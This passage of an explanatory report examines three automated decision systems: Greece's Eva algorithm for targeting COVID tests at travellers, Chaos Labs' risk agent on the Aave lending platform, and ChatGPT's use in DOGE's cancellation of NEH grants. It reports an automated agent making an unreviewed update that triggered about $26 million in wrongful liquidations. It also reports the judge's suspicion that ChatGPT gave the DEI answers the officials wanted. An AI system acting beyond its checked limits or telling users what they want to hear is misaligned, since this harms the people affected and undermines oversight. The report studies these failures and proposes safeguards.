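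Eva gave each type a score called an optimistic Gittins index, which rises with estimated prevalence and with uncertainty about that estimate. If two types have an estimate of 0.2%, one from 5,000 tests and the other from 100, the second gets the higher score because its true prevalence might be much higher. Eva assigned a test to the type with the highest score, recalculated that type's score, and repeated this until the tests ran out. If the type was arriving at several entry points, Eva assigned the test to the one with the most tests left, which kept tests at small entry points available for rarer types. The software then picked individual travellers at random within each type.

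Eva allocated thousands of tests before any results came back, so an uncertain type would have kept its high score all night and received far too many tests. To prevent this, the designers had Eva count each test as soon as it was allocated, using the expected result. For a type with an estimate of 0.2%, each new test counted as 0.002 of a positive and 0.998 of a negative. This left the estimate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so the type's score fell and Eva allocated tests to other types.

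Bastani and colleagues recomputed the allocation for 1 September 2020 to show how much this adjustment mattered. One country had an estimated 2.89 cases per 1,000 travellers and another had 0.54. Without the adjustment, Eva would have tested about 30% of travellers from the first country and over half of those from the second. With it, Eva tested nearly everyone from the first and very few from the second.

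The designers also tuned the system so that any type with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests every 14 days, which they describe as roughly enough to distinguish a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. On average, 500 tests would find 2.5 cases at the higher rate and 0.5 at the lower, but about 8% of the time they would find none even at the higher rate.

Some of the officials and experts working on the project at first thought it was wasteful to test travellers who seemed safe. The designers persuaded them with charts of the range of plausible prevalence for each type of traveller, which showed that a type with a moderate estimate and a wide range might have a dangerously high prevalence. For most of the season, about 40% of tests were exploratory, meaning that they went to travellers whom Eva would not have tested if it had followed only the highest estimates. Most of these tests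 went to types of medium prevalence, and the average estimated prevalence among tested travellers was only about 20% lower than it would have been without exploration.

### Estimating what random testing would have found

Greece knew how many infected travellers it had found using Eva, but not how many another method would have found among those it hadn't tested. The designers used off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how a different policy would have performed. Their version, inverse propensity weighting, weights each recorded case by how likely Eva and the other policy each were to find it.

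If 10,000 travellers arrived and there were 1,700 tests, random testing would give each traveller a 17% chance of being tested. Eva would instead concentrate the tests on a high-risk group.

| Group | Arrivals | Eva's tests | Chance of a test under Eva | Cases Eva finds | Cases random testing would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,000 | 800 | 0.8 | 8 | 8 × 0.17/0.8 = 1.7 |
| Low risk | 9,000 | 900 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 × 0.17/0.1 = 1.7 |
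| Total | 10,000 | 1,700 | | 9 | 3.4 |

Eva finds 8 infected people by testing 80% of the high-risk group, so that group probably has 10. It finds 1 by testing 10% of the low-risk group, which also suggests 10. Random testing would find 17% of these 20 infected people, or 3.4, which is 38% of the 9 that Eva finds.

Half of that estimate depends on one positive test in the low-risk group. If Eva had found no cases there, the estimate would be 1.7 against 8, or 21%. If it had found two, it would be 5.1 against 10, or 51%. Neither result would be surprising, because with 900 tests and a true rate of 1 in 900, the chance of finding no cases is about 37% and the chance of finding exactly two is about 18%. The real calculation used almost three months of data and many more cases, but each positive from a group that Eva rarely tested still had a large weight.

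The method also rests on assumptions. Every group that the alternative policy would test must have had some chance of a test under Eva, which exploration helped to ensure. Within a group, the choice of whom to test must have been unrelated to infection. If border staff had sent coughing travellers for tests, for example, the cases found would have been unrepresentative. Staff did choose some people at their own discretion, but the designers excluded them, and they were only 0.6% of arrivals. The calculation also needs the number of arrivals, which the designers had to estimate because some people filled in the form and never travelled. Finally, the method assumes that a different testing rule would not have changed who came.

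To reduce noise, the designers dropped the combinations of day, place and type with the most extreme 2.5% of weights, and removed the same cases from Eva's total. This is common practice, but it may favour Eva slightly, because large weights belong to groups that Eva tested much less than the alternative would have.

### How much better Eva did

In the peak season, from 6 August to 1 October, Eva processed about 41,830 forms a day and tested 16.7% of arriving households. The designers compared it with random testing and with three rules that tested travellers in proportion to their country's published cases per head, deaths per head or share of tests that came back positive. The table gives the cases each alternative would have found, as a percentage of Eva's, with one standard deviation in brackets.

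| Alternative policy | Peak season | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% (±8.7) | 73.5% (±11.0) |
| Cases per head | 69.0% (±9.4) | 91.5% (±11.7) |
| Deaths per head | 72.7% (±10.6) | 88.8% (±10.5) |
| Share of tests positive | 79.7% (±9.3) | 87.1% (±10.4) |

In the peak season, Eva therefore found about 1.85 times as many cases as random testing would have. The *Nature* editorial, *Greece used AI to curb COVID* (2021), gives a figure of two to four times, but that was the greatest advantage, not the season's average. Targeting mattered less in October, when fewer tourists came and Greece could test a larger share of arrivals, about 31%.

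Eva's advantage over random testing in the peak season is fairly certain. It found between about 1.4 and 2.7 times as many cases, allowing two standard deviations either way. Its advantage over the rules based on published figures is less certain. The best of these rules, which used the share of positive tests, was within about two standard deviations of matching Eva at the peak, and in October all three rules were within 1.25. The designers calculated these margins on worst-case assumptions, so the real uncertainty may be smaller. They also gave the other rules an advantage by using published figures that included later corrections.

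The COVID-19 figures that countries published at the time were poor. Between mid-April and early July 2020, 51% of the daily figures for tests performed were undefined, and Spain once reported a negative number of deaths to correct an earlier total. The figures also described each country's whole population, which could differ from its travellers to Greece. German travellers, for instance, were younger than German adults in general.

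Bastani and colleagues also trained models to predict from the published figures whether more than 0.5% of a country's travellers were infected. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.504 and 0.523. Allowing for fixed differences between countries raised the score to 0.622. Their conclusion that published figures were of almost no use for this purpose seems too strong, because the rule based on positive tests found far more cases than random testing in their own comparison. The models were also scored against Eva's estimates rather than true infection rates, and errors in those estimates would have lowered the scores.

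The people who designed Eva also evaluated it, and several co-authors disclose that they sat on the Greek task force. The *Nature* editorial points to the need for independent checks of the system's accuracy. The designers' evaluation method, inverse propensity weighting, partly addresses this concern because it does not require Eva's own risk estimates to be correct. They also published their code and summary data. But the Greek government holds the detailed records and can release them only for certain kinds of research. For privacy reasons, the designers report all their results as ratios, without the number of infected travellers.

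None of these comparisons measures how many infections Eva prevented inside Greece, or how well it would have worked without exploration. Greece went back into lockdown when Eva's season ended, but this is weak evidence about whether the border tests worked, because the virus was also spreading among residents.

### What officials kept for themselves

Eva selected who was tested, within limits that officials set. The General Secretariat of Public Health set each entry point's test budget and adjusted the budgets during the summer. These budgets depended on 32 laboratories, about 400 health workers and the couriers who carried the samples.

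Officials also used traditional decision-support software to choose which laboratories would serve which entry points. A denser network of routes would find slightly more infections but cost more to run. Officials were reluctant or unable to say how many euros detecting an infection was worth, so the designers built a tool that showed the results of different trade-offs and let officials choose. This tool supported a decision that officials would make once, while another program in the same project made thousands of decisions a day.

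People also decided which countries to restrict. Eva's estimates identified candidates for the grey list, and officials typically began discussing a country when its estimated prevalence reached about 0.5%. The task force then considered the case, and the prime minister's office reviewed and authorised the decision. Ten countries went on the list that summer. The designers could in theory have given Eva a cut-off and let it apply the restrictions automatically, but officials preferred to keep some room for other considerations. These mattered because grey-listing a country cut arrivals from it by about 39% within a week.

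Even so, Eva influenced these decisions by providing evidence that nobody else had. It detected rises in infection a median of nine days earlier than models limited to public data, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Bastani and colleagues estimate that grey-listing countries early kept out additional infected travellers, equal to 6.7% of the number Eva caught at the peak. They assume that Greece would otherwise have restricted the same countries exactly nine days later. This is a rough average, because public figures lagged by about one day for some countries and about 16 days for others.

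Officials could stop using Eva at any time, and a poor allocation of tests lasted only until the next midnight, but they could not call back an infected traveller whom Eva had not selected for testing. One of the researchers told The Batch, in *Who Needs a Covid Test?*, that the Greek authorities stopped using Eva when vaccines arrived and tests became easier to obtain, and instead asked every visitor for proof of vaccination or a negative test.

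### Fairness by origin, and privacy

Two healthy travellers on the same ferry could have very different chances of a test because they came from different countries. Anyone Eva selected had to give a sample and isolate for a day or two of their holiday. AlgorithmWatch's *Visa-free travelers to the EU will undergo “risk” checks from 2023* reports a related objection to the EU's planned screening of visa-free travellers. Critics argue that scoring people by nationality can amount to unlawful indirect discrimination even where the law does not class nationality as sensitive data. Eva used the place a traveller came from rather than their nationality, but the two often coincide. Being selected by Eva also had milder consequences than being flagged by the EU system, which might lead to refusal of entry.

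Eva's designers argue that using travellers' origin was justified because it predicted infection and because the usual alternative was a cruder rule about origin. A grey or red list places the same burden on everyone from a country, often based on figures for people who had not travelled. Eva's estimates came from tests on travellers, and white-listed travellers it did not pick could continue without delay. This is a good argument against blanket restrictions but a weaker one against random testing, which would have treated all origins alike, though it would have missed nearly half the cases that Eva found at the peak.

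Eva avoided a feedback loop that is common with risk scores. If police patrol a district more heavily because it has more recorded crime, the patrols may record still more crime there. Eva used the share of tests that were positive, not the number of positives, and picked travellers at random within each type, so testing a group more heavily made its estimate more accurate without pushing it up. Some unfairness unrelated to infection remained, because entry points differed widely in how many tests they had per arrival. On one day, the type with the lowest estimated risk received many tests simply because its travellers landed where tests were plentiful.

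To protect privacy, the designers worked with lawyers, epidemiologists and data protection officers to keep the form short. They left out questions about occupation and medical history because these would have been too intrusive, although the answers might have improved the predictions. The government held the personal data, and Eva received only grouped records or records without names.

Eva's designers give an example of how people can be identified even after their names are removed. If only one woman in her thirties arrived from the Maltese region of Gozo on 1 August and she tested positive, anyone with the airline's passenger list could work out her name from a record of age group, gender, region, date and result. A common safeguard is to keep every group above a minimum size, but Eva's designers could not control how many people of each type would arrive.

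The civil protection ministry also combined Eva's risk estimates with the destinations travellers gave on their entry forms to find parts of Greece that were probably receiving many infected visitors. It sent mobile testing teams to those areas and could tighten social distancing rules there, including for residents.

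## A lending platform that let an automated agent change its risk settings

Aave is a lending service that runs on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. Depositors put in digital tokens, and borrowers take tokens out and pay interest. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain, hold the funds and apply the rules without loan officers. Aave has no practical way to pursue a borrower who disappears, so borrowers must first post collateral worth more than the loan.

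If the collateral loses too much value, the contracts let anyone repay some of the debt and take collateral in return, at a small discount. This forced sale is called liquidation, and traders run programs that look for loans to liquidate. A loan qualifies when its health factor falls below 1:

health factor = value of collateral × liquidation threshold / debt

Suppose a borrower posts collateral worth $100,000, the threshold is 95% and she owes $93,000. Her health factor is 95,000 / 93,000, or about 1.02. If the price of her collateral fell by 3%, her health factor would drop to 0.99 and traders could liquidate her loan.

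The liquidation threshold is a policy because it applies to every borrower with that kind of collateral. The interest rates and the caps on how much of each token people can deposit or borrow are policies too. People who hold Aave's own token, collectively called the DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), vote on these rules. By 2025 they had begun to let a contractor's software change some of the settings without a vote.

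### From votes to stewards to agents

At first every change needed a vote. Most proposals about risk settings were small and uncontroversial, and voters approved them unanimously. Each new blockchain that Aave joined brought more of these proposals. To spare voters, the DAO let two contractors, known as risk stewards, make routine changes. They were Chaos Labs, which models financial risk, and BGD Labs, which wrote software for Aave. Both had to sign each change, and a contract restricted what they could alter, according to the proposal reproduced by Goverland, a site that tracks such votes.

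Chaos Labs' software then took over part of the stewards' work. One pilot set interest rates for a single token, and another adjusted deposit and borrowing caps on the Arbitrum blockchain. A later proposal on Goverland reports 55 changes on Arbitrum without a problem and recommends adding two more blockchains. The software could raise a cap by at most 30% at a time, while the stewards could double it. Chaos Labs' *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* also left markets below $5 million to people, because small markets are more volatile and a 30% step might be too small for them.

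In November 2025, token holders approved Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *Chaos Risk Agents*, a common framework for all these automated changes. Chaos Labs' computers calculated a new value and published it on the blockchain. A small contract, the agent, compared the value with fixed limits and wrote it into Aave if it passed. For example, *AGRS (Risk Stewards) migration to Risk Agents* lists a limit of 4 percentage points every eight hours for one part of the interest rate. The DAO owned the agent contracts and could withdraw their permissions, but it did not own the software that calculated the values and could not inspect it.

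In February 2026 the software made 179 changes to settings for one family of bond-like tokens, 34 changes to caps and 29 changes to interest rates, according to Chaos Labs' monthly update (2026). Together they average more than eight a day, which would be far too many for voters and a heavy load for two stewards.

The Risk Agent that failed in March was a calculating program, not a language model. Its published method for the setting that caused the failure was to copy an exchange rate from about a week earlier. It was agentic only in that it was meant to keep a price limit up to date without anyone approving each change.

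### The price cap

The setting concerned a token called wstETH. Owners of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, can earn rewards by committing it to help run the network. A token called stETH represents this committed ether, and wstETH is a version of stETH that gains value as the rewards accumulate. By March 2026 one wstETH was worth about 1.229 stETH.

Aave uses this exchange rate to value collateral, so an attacker who could inflate it would be able to borrow against value that did not exist. To prevent this, BGD Labs designed a cap on how fast the rate can rise. Chaos Labs' *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025) gives the formula, which can be written as

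cap = R + G × (t − t₀)

R is a stored exchange rate, t₀ is its date, t is the present and G is the growth allowed per second. If the live rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap. The stored rate is normally at least a week old, so that a brief manipulation does not become the new reference.

The cap gets looser when nobody refreshes R and t₀. In Chaos Labs' example for wstETH, the cap allowed growth of 9.68% a year, while the real rate grew by about 3.1%. The gap widened every month, until an attacker could have inflated the rate by as much as 9% before the cap stopped it. With monthly refreshes, the live rate would have stayed within about 0.7% of the cap. Chaos Labs proposed that its software refresh the two values, and token holders agreed in July 2025.

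LlamaRisk, a second risk contractor that the DAO partly funds, supported the proposal but warned that a growth allowance set too low would push the cap below the true rate and undervalue people's collateral. It was concerned that borrowers could borrow less, and did not mention liquidation.

### The update of 10 March 2026

The DAO's authorisation for the price-cap agent took effect on the morning of 10 March 2026. About two hours later, at 11:46 UTC, the agent made its first update.

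Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains what went wrong. The stored ratio for wstETH was 1.1572, and nobody had refreshed it for over a year. The software tried to replace it with the rate from seven days before, 1.2282. That was a rise of 6.1%, but the contract allowed only 3% every three days, so the stored ratio rose to 1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919. The contract did not limit changes to the stored date, which moved to 3 March. Aave then calculated the cap as though the rate on 3 March had been 1.1919.

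The second row of this table shows what happened. The other two apply the same formula to combinations that would have been consistent.

| | Stored ratio | Age of stored date | Growth allowed since then | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full change | 1.2282 | 7 days | 0.002 | 1.230 |
| The change that took effect | 1.1919 | 7 days | 0.002 | 1.194 |
| The smaller ratio with an older date | 1.1919 | About 4 months | 0.038 | 1.230 |

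The real rate rises by 0.06% to 0.08% a week, so on 10 March it was about 1.229. A cap of 1.230 would have been just above it, but the actual cap was about 2.85% below it, and Aave immediately valued all wstETH collateral at the lower figure. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) gives a market rate of around 1.228, which is close to the week-old figure and would make the gap slightly smaller.

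Each rule was sensible. The 3% limit restricted how far a faulty or hijacked agent could raise the cap at once, and the week-old date kept brief manipulations from affecting the reference. But the ratio and the date describe a single past observation, and the limit applied only to the ratio. The designers meant their safeguard to prevent too high a price, but it helped make the price too low. If the agent had done nothing, the old cap would have remained too loose to protect much against an attack, but no borrower would have lost money that day.

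### Two minutes of liquidations

Many of the borrowers were using wstETH to multiply their returns. They deposited it, borrowed ether, bought more wstETH and deposited that too. Aave permits especially large loans when the prices of the collateral and the debt normally move together, as those of wstETH and ether do, so such borrowers often have health factors only slightly above 1. When Aave cut its valuation of wstETH by 2.85%, traders could liquidate loans with health factors below about 1.0288, which would have included the loan in the example at the start of this section.

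The update took effect one block after Chaos Labs' software submitted it, with no human review, according to Rekt's *Aave*. The first liquidations came in the same block as the update. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) counts 47 liquidations in two minutes and finds that every loan had been above the limit one block earlier. According to Chaos Labs, the liquidations affected 34 accounts and about 10,938 wstETH.

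Published totals range from $26 million to $27 million or slightly more, probably because people measured different things. Chaos Labs gives $26 million. In LlamaRisk's breakdown, traders repaid $26.6 million of debt and took collateral worth $27.6 million. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* gives a total of $26.9 million, based on Chaos Labs' dashboard.

The liquidations also cancelled the borrowers' debts, so the borrowers lost only part of that sum. For every $100 of debt a trader repaid, Aave gave the trader wstETH that it valued at $101, including the usual 1% discount, but that was worth about $104 at the correct price. LlamaRisk puts the total loss at $1.03 million, of which $761,000 came from the wrong price and $267,000 from the discount on liquidations that should not have happened.

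Chaos Labs confirmed at 13:13 that it had paused its automated updates. The stewards corrected the price at 15:54, four hours and eight minutes after the update. While they worked, they also cut the limit on borrowing wstETH to a single token. Rolling back the setting did not reverse the sales of the 34 account holders' collateral, which had happened within the first two minutes. Even a very alert operator would have had little chance of stopping those sales, so the useful checks were those that could run before the update.

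TokenLogic, another contractor on the project, proposed in *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) that the DAO refund the borrowers about 513 ether. It counted 155 ether already recovered from fees and from a firm that assembles transactions into blocks. BGD Labs later negotiated the return of another 41.62 ether from one of the traders. That left the DAO's treasury to pay 316.94 ether, or roughly $650,000 at the price on the day of the incident.

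A forum member supported the refund but wanted the responsible contractor to repay the treasury, arguing that contractors have little reason to test thoroughly if the DAO always pays for their mistakes. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the software, but its compensation plan left the treasury to cover the remaining cost.

### Rare accident or predictable failure

In its follow-up to the *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs called the failure an "integration gap" between its own software and the contracts, and a "narrow edge case". Its systems had made thousands of changes safely, and the price cap had worked for about two years. The same 3% limit applied to many tokens, some of which gain value much faster than wstETH. In regular use, wstETH would never need a 6.1% change. It needed one here only because the stored ratio was so old. Chaos Labs' simulation system and tests did not cover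 such an old ratio.

In the *Post-Mortem* discussion (2026), LlamaRisk called the failure "deterministic and reproducible". The contract's 3% limit was fixed and known, and the same inputs would produce the same bad cap every time. Chaos Labs could have applied the update to a private copy of the blockchain's current state and checked whether Aave would start capping the price. More simply, it could have compared the new cap with the live rate.

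LlamaRisk has the stronger argument. The thousands of safe changes came from other agents, or from the price cap before this agent controlled it, so the agent had no record of its own. Chaos Labs is right that monthly updates would have avoided the problem, since the rate moves by only about 0.3% a month. But it had given old ratios as its reason for building the agent, so a first update from a ratio more than a year old was the case that most needed testing.

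LlamaRisk also had something to gain, since in the same post it asked to become one of the stewards who sign changes, and it later asked for a larger budget. This is a reason for caution about its recommendations, but anyone can check the point about simulation using the numbers Chaos Labs published.

Its complaint about secrecy is harder to assess. LlamaRisk could see the changes that reached the blockchain but not the code that produced them, so it could not have known that the software would move the date without the full change in the ratio. But the formula, the limit and the old ratio were all visible, and LlamaRisk itself says that reviewers can usefully assess an agent without its code by working out the worst change its limits permit. Nobody published such a review before the DAO switched the agent on.

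### The interest-rate agent in February

Three weeks before the price-cap failure, LlamaRisk had criticised another of Chaos Labs' agents, which adjusted interest rates. Aave raises the cost of borrowing a token as more of the deposits are out on loan. Above a chosen level of use, the rate climbs steeply so that borrowers repay and depositors can withdraw. For ether on Aave's main market, the rate above that level was

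rate = a + b × (u − k) / (1 − k)

where u is the share of deposits on loan, k is the level at which the steep part begins, a is the rate at that level and b is the steepness. The agent controlled b. According to the method that token holders had approved, b would rise while u stayed above k and fall afterwards, always within fixed limits. The published starting value was 8%.

On 6 February 2026, the share of deposits out on loan (u) passed 92%, the level above which the interest rate rises more steeply. Six hours later u had reached 95.42%, and the agent cut b, the most the formula can add to the rate above that level, from 8% to 6.5%, according to blockchain records analysed in LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026). With a, the rate at 92%, set to 2.35%, the formula gives an interest rate of 5.1% after the cut, compared with 5.8% if b had stayed at 8%. If b had been 20%, the fixed value Aave used before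 the agent, the rate would have been 10.9%. Later in the month b stayed below 8% for 125 hours in a row. During that time u reached 99.85%, which left almost nothing for depositors to withdraw.

Chaos Labs replied that the cut was deliberate. The returns on committed ether had fallen, and people who wanted to commit more faced a queue of over 60 days. A sharp rise in rates might have forced heavily indebted borrowers to sell all at once. Chaos Labs described 8% as a starting point that it could revise, not a floor. It also noted that depositors withdrew more than 600,000 ether from 2 February and that the market recovered without losses from unpaid debt.

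These may have been good reasons for keeping rates low. But the published specification, as LlamaRisk quotes it, describes the starting value as the minimum for each market and states that limits will be "enforced mechanically, not heuristically", so a reader would reasonably have taken 8% for a floor. The good outcome is also weak evidence, because nobody knows what would have happened with higher rates. If Chaos Labs cut the rate deliberately, the contractor's staff were using their own judgement to set a rate that voters thought a formula would set.

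### Checking the result as well as the inputs

After the March failure, Chaos Labs proposed choosing a stored date to fit whatever ratio the limit allows, as in the third row of the earlier table. If a ratio was so old that the agent would need many small steps to update it, people would make the change under supervision. Chaos Labs' software would also reject any update that would put the cap below the live rate plus a margin for expected growth. This check would have stopped the update of 10 March, but it would run on Chaos Labs' own computers, so the DAO would have to trust that it existed and worked.

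A check in the contract itself would be easier to verify but harder to design. One forum member suggested pausing liquidations whenever a price fell suspiciously. Chaos Labs objected that the cap sometimes has to be below the live rate to reject an inflated one. If an attacker pushed the rate from 1.229 to 1.400, a rule that always kept the cap above the live rate would let the attack succeed. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs were discussing how to limit the damage from a bad update without weakening the protection.

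LlamaRisk asked for simulation before every update and for a published worst-case review before the DAO gave any agent new powers. The reviewer would assume that the agent makes the most extreme change its limits permit and work out what would happen to users. For the price cap, the reviewer would have to check the ratio and the date together. A ratio of 1.1919 is harmless with a date four months old but causes liquidations with a date one week old, so checking each setting separately would miss the danger. Google's engineers had similarly limited the resulting temperatures as well as the settings in their cooling trials.

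LlamaRisk's request to sign changes would have done less to prevent this failure. The stewards' signatures applied to changes that people made by hand, and the agent's update did not need any. If every automated change needed a signature, someone would have to approve more than eight a day, nearly all of them routine. An automatic simulation could check them all and send only the failures to a person.

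A delay would also allow time for review. *Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)* proposed a waiting period before manual changes took effect. The same delay might be acceptable for a price cap that needs updating once a month, but not for an interest rate that has to respond to a rush of withdrawals.

### Back to manual control

Chaos Labs announced in April 2026 that it was leaving Aave, citing inadequate funding and a disagreement over how to manage risk, yyctrader reported in *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment and Inadequate Funding*. BGD Labs had left a few days earlier. Aave's founder says in MPost's *Aave's Stani Kulechov Responds To Chaos Labs Exit* that Chaos Labs' proposals included a single risk manager for the platform, and that Aave refused this because it wanted more than one supplier. Neither side gave the March failure as the cause, though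 it probably strained the relationship.

The automated updates stopped on 8 April. LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, the company that develops Aave, became the two stewards, and both must sign each change. According to LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026), people now handle the settings that the agents used to change, including the price caps. LlamaRisk got the signing role it had asked for in March and took over most of Chaos Labs' work. One forum member asked what would happen if the two stewards disagreed. LlamaRisk answered that the arrangement was the same as before, with different signers.

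LlamaRisk regards manual control as temporary, because it takes a lot of work and depends on a few people. *Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* proposes new automation, first for the bond-like tokens and later for the price cap. The DAO would own all the contracts, and an outside firm would audit them and the code that does the calculation. LlamaRisk itself could still adjust the numbers that govern the calculation, but no longer unseen, because the blockchain would record those numbers and every change to them.

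Aave calculates the price of these bond-like tokens from a discount rate, and the new design limits how far one change to that rate can lower the price. LlamaRisk tested it with a limit of 0.1% per update and a minimum wait between updates. Price rises have no such limit, because they cannot push a borrower into liquidation. If a similar limit had applied to updates of the wstETH price cap, the fall of 2.85% on 10 March could not have happened in one step, and the stewards would have had time to notice the mistake. However, when a token really does lose value, Aave would overvalue it for longer, and depositors would bear more of the risk.

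## US humanities grants cancelled on a chatbot's classifications

In the first three days of April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, museums, universities and others learned by email that their grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had been cancelled. The NEH is the US government agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. The cancelled grants were worth more than $100 million. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump had created in January, chose which grants to cancel, partly with the help of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT.

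ChatGPT's role in the cancellations was, by design, decision support. It answered one question about each grant, and people did everything else. It had no access to the NEH's payments, files or email, whereas Aave's agent could write a new value into a live lending system.

Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, heard the lawsuits that grant holders and scholarly associations brought. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), she reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

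### From a spreadsheet to a letter

An application to the NEH normally goes through a panel of outside experts, the agency's staff and a council of private citizens before the chair decides. The agency almost never cancelled a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of terminations, which involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

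In January and February 2025, Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "environmental justice" or "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed, and to review all their grants within 30 days. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since President Biden took office and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

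Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, the two DOGE officials, met the NEH's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On 13 March, Wolfson sent them the staff's ratings. Fox then went back to the grants the staff had marked "not applicable", looking for more to cancel.

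He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. He copied the answers word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale", then combined them with the staff's ratings to make the lists of grants to cancel. Fox and Cavanaugh did not open the applications, the experts' reviews or the projects' websites.

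Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, did not know that a chatbot had written the reasons in the lists he received. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that projects should keep their money if the stated reason showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice, and Fox sent most of the letters the next day.

DOGE staff drafted the letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the NEH. An earlier order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) describes identical emails to at least 1,400 recipients. The version McMahon reproduces says that the grant no longer serves the agency's priorities and that the NEH is redirecting its money to the president's agenda. It mentions neither DEI nor the reason in the spreadsheet, so recipients who wanted to object had no way of knowing what to dispute.

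### What the prompt could establish

These are some of the grants to which ChatGPT answered yes, with the reasons it gave.

| Project | Reason in the spreadsheet |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | "preserving and celebrating the historic architecture and culture" of the period |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
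| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | "sharing valuable cultural heritage" |
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction | "a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics" |

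The last reason is unrelated to DEI under any common definition. The full answer was also nearly 180 characters long, which exceeded the limit Fox had set.

Under the executive orders, DEI grants were to be cancelled, but someone still had to decide which grants those were. Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI, so its answers largely determined which of the grants he put through it counted. He testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT could not change the policy, but its answers affected what the policy meant in practice.

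Because the question included the words "at all", even a slight connection to diversity counted. Most work in the humanities concerns some group's culture, language or past, so a model can truthfully connect almost any of it to diversity. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT gave the answers it guessed the officials wanted. That is plausible, but nobody tested it, and the wording of the question could have produced many of the same answers on its own.

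A "yes" also did not measure how important the connection was, or account for the project's scholarly value or the money already spent. The connection could even be a reason to fund a project, because the law that governs the NEH directs it to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American heritage, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. A project to digitise African-American newspapers from California closely fitted that instruction, and ChatGPT marked it as DEI because it would preserve "underrepresented voices".

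The explanations are poor evidence of how ChatGPT reached its answers. A chatbot produces its text in order, so unless it works through the question first, it writes "Yes" before any reason, and the explanation then supports the answer already given. The answers could also be inconsistent. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, explaining that the series would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, saying that the programme "focuses on veterans".

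McMahon chose her examples to illustrate the problem, so they show that there were serious errors but not how common they were. She counts 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled because it identified them as related to DEI. The spreadsheet cells she cites for the prompt run from row 2 to row 1163, which would make 1,162 descriptions. If each row held one grant and all 1,057 came from this sheet, ChatGPT answered yes 91% of the time. But the 1,057 may include grants that NEH staff had rated themselves. It is safer to say that they made up 72% of the approximately 1,477 grants on DOGE's lists to cancel.

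Neither percentage is an error rate. Suppose 200 of the 1,162 grants promoted DEI under an agreed definition, and ChatGPT said yes to all 200 and to 857 others. It would have missed none of the DEI grants, but 81% of its "yes" answers would be wrong. To estimate the error rate, DOGE could have asked two specialists to read the full applications for 100 randomly chosen grants, apply a written definition and compare their answers with ChatGPT's. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh meaningfully checked whether the reasons made sense.

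### Why the answers settled outcomes

The police sergeant in Santa Clara could ignore his computer's suggestions because he knew the area and the decision was his. At the NEH, people who knew little about the field made the decisions, and those who knew it had no power to change them. McDonald, for example, could recognise a bad reason for classifying a grant. Lawyers later showed him the entry for a project to digitise flap books, old medical volumes with movable parts, which ChatGPT had connected to "inclusivity". He agreed that the entry mischaracterised the grant, but Fox and Cavanaugh had already overruled him on such cases.

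Fox and Cavanaugh were also in a hurry. Fox told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh testified that no pressure had come from the White House and called the message a tactic to speed things up. Reading more than a thousand applications would have taken weeks, but a column of one-line reasons let the officials finish a list without opening any of them.

Cavanaugh agreed under questioning that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. So ChatGPT's "yes" on whether a grant related to DEI in effect became a decision as soon as Fox copied it into the spreadsheet. European law has its own tests for when a score counts as a decision.

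The number of grants that would have survived without ChatGPT is less clear. About 420 of the 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists were not among the 1,057 classified as DEI, and DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as George Washington's papers. If these counts cover the same grants, DOGE cancelled about nine in ten of those not classified as DEI, so a "no" from ChatGPT gave a grant little protection. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with a clean slate, as far as possible. For many grants, ChatGPT may have done little more than supply a reason for a cancellation that DOGE would have made anyway.

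### The ruling of 7 May 2026

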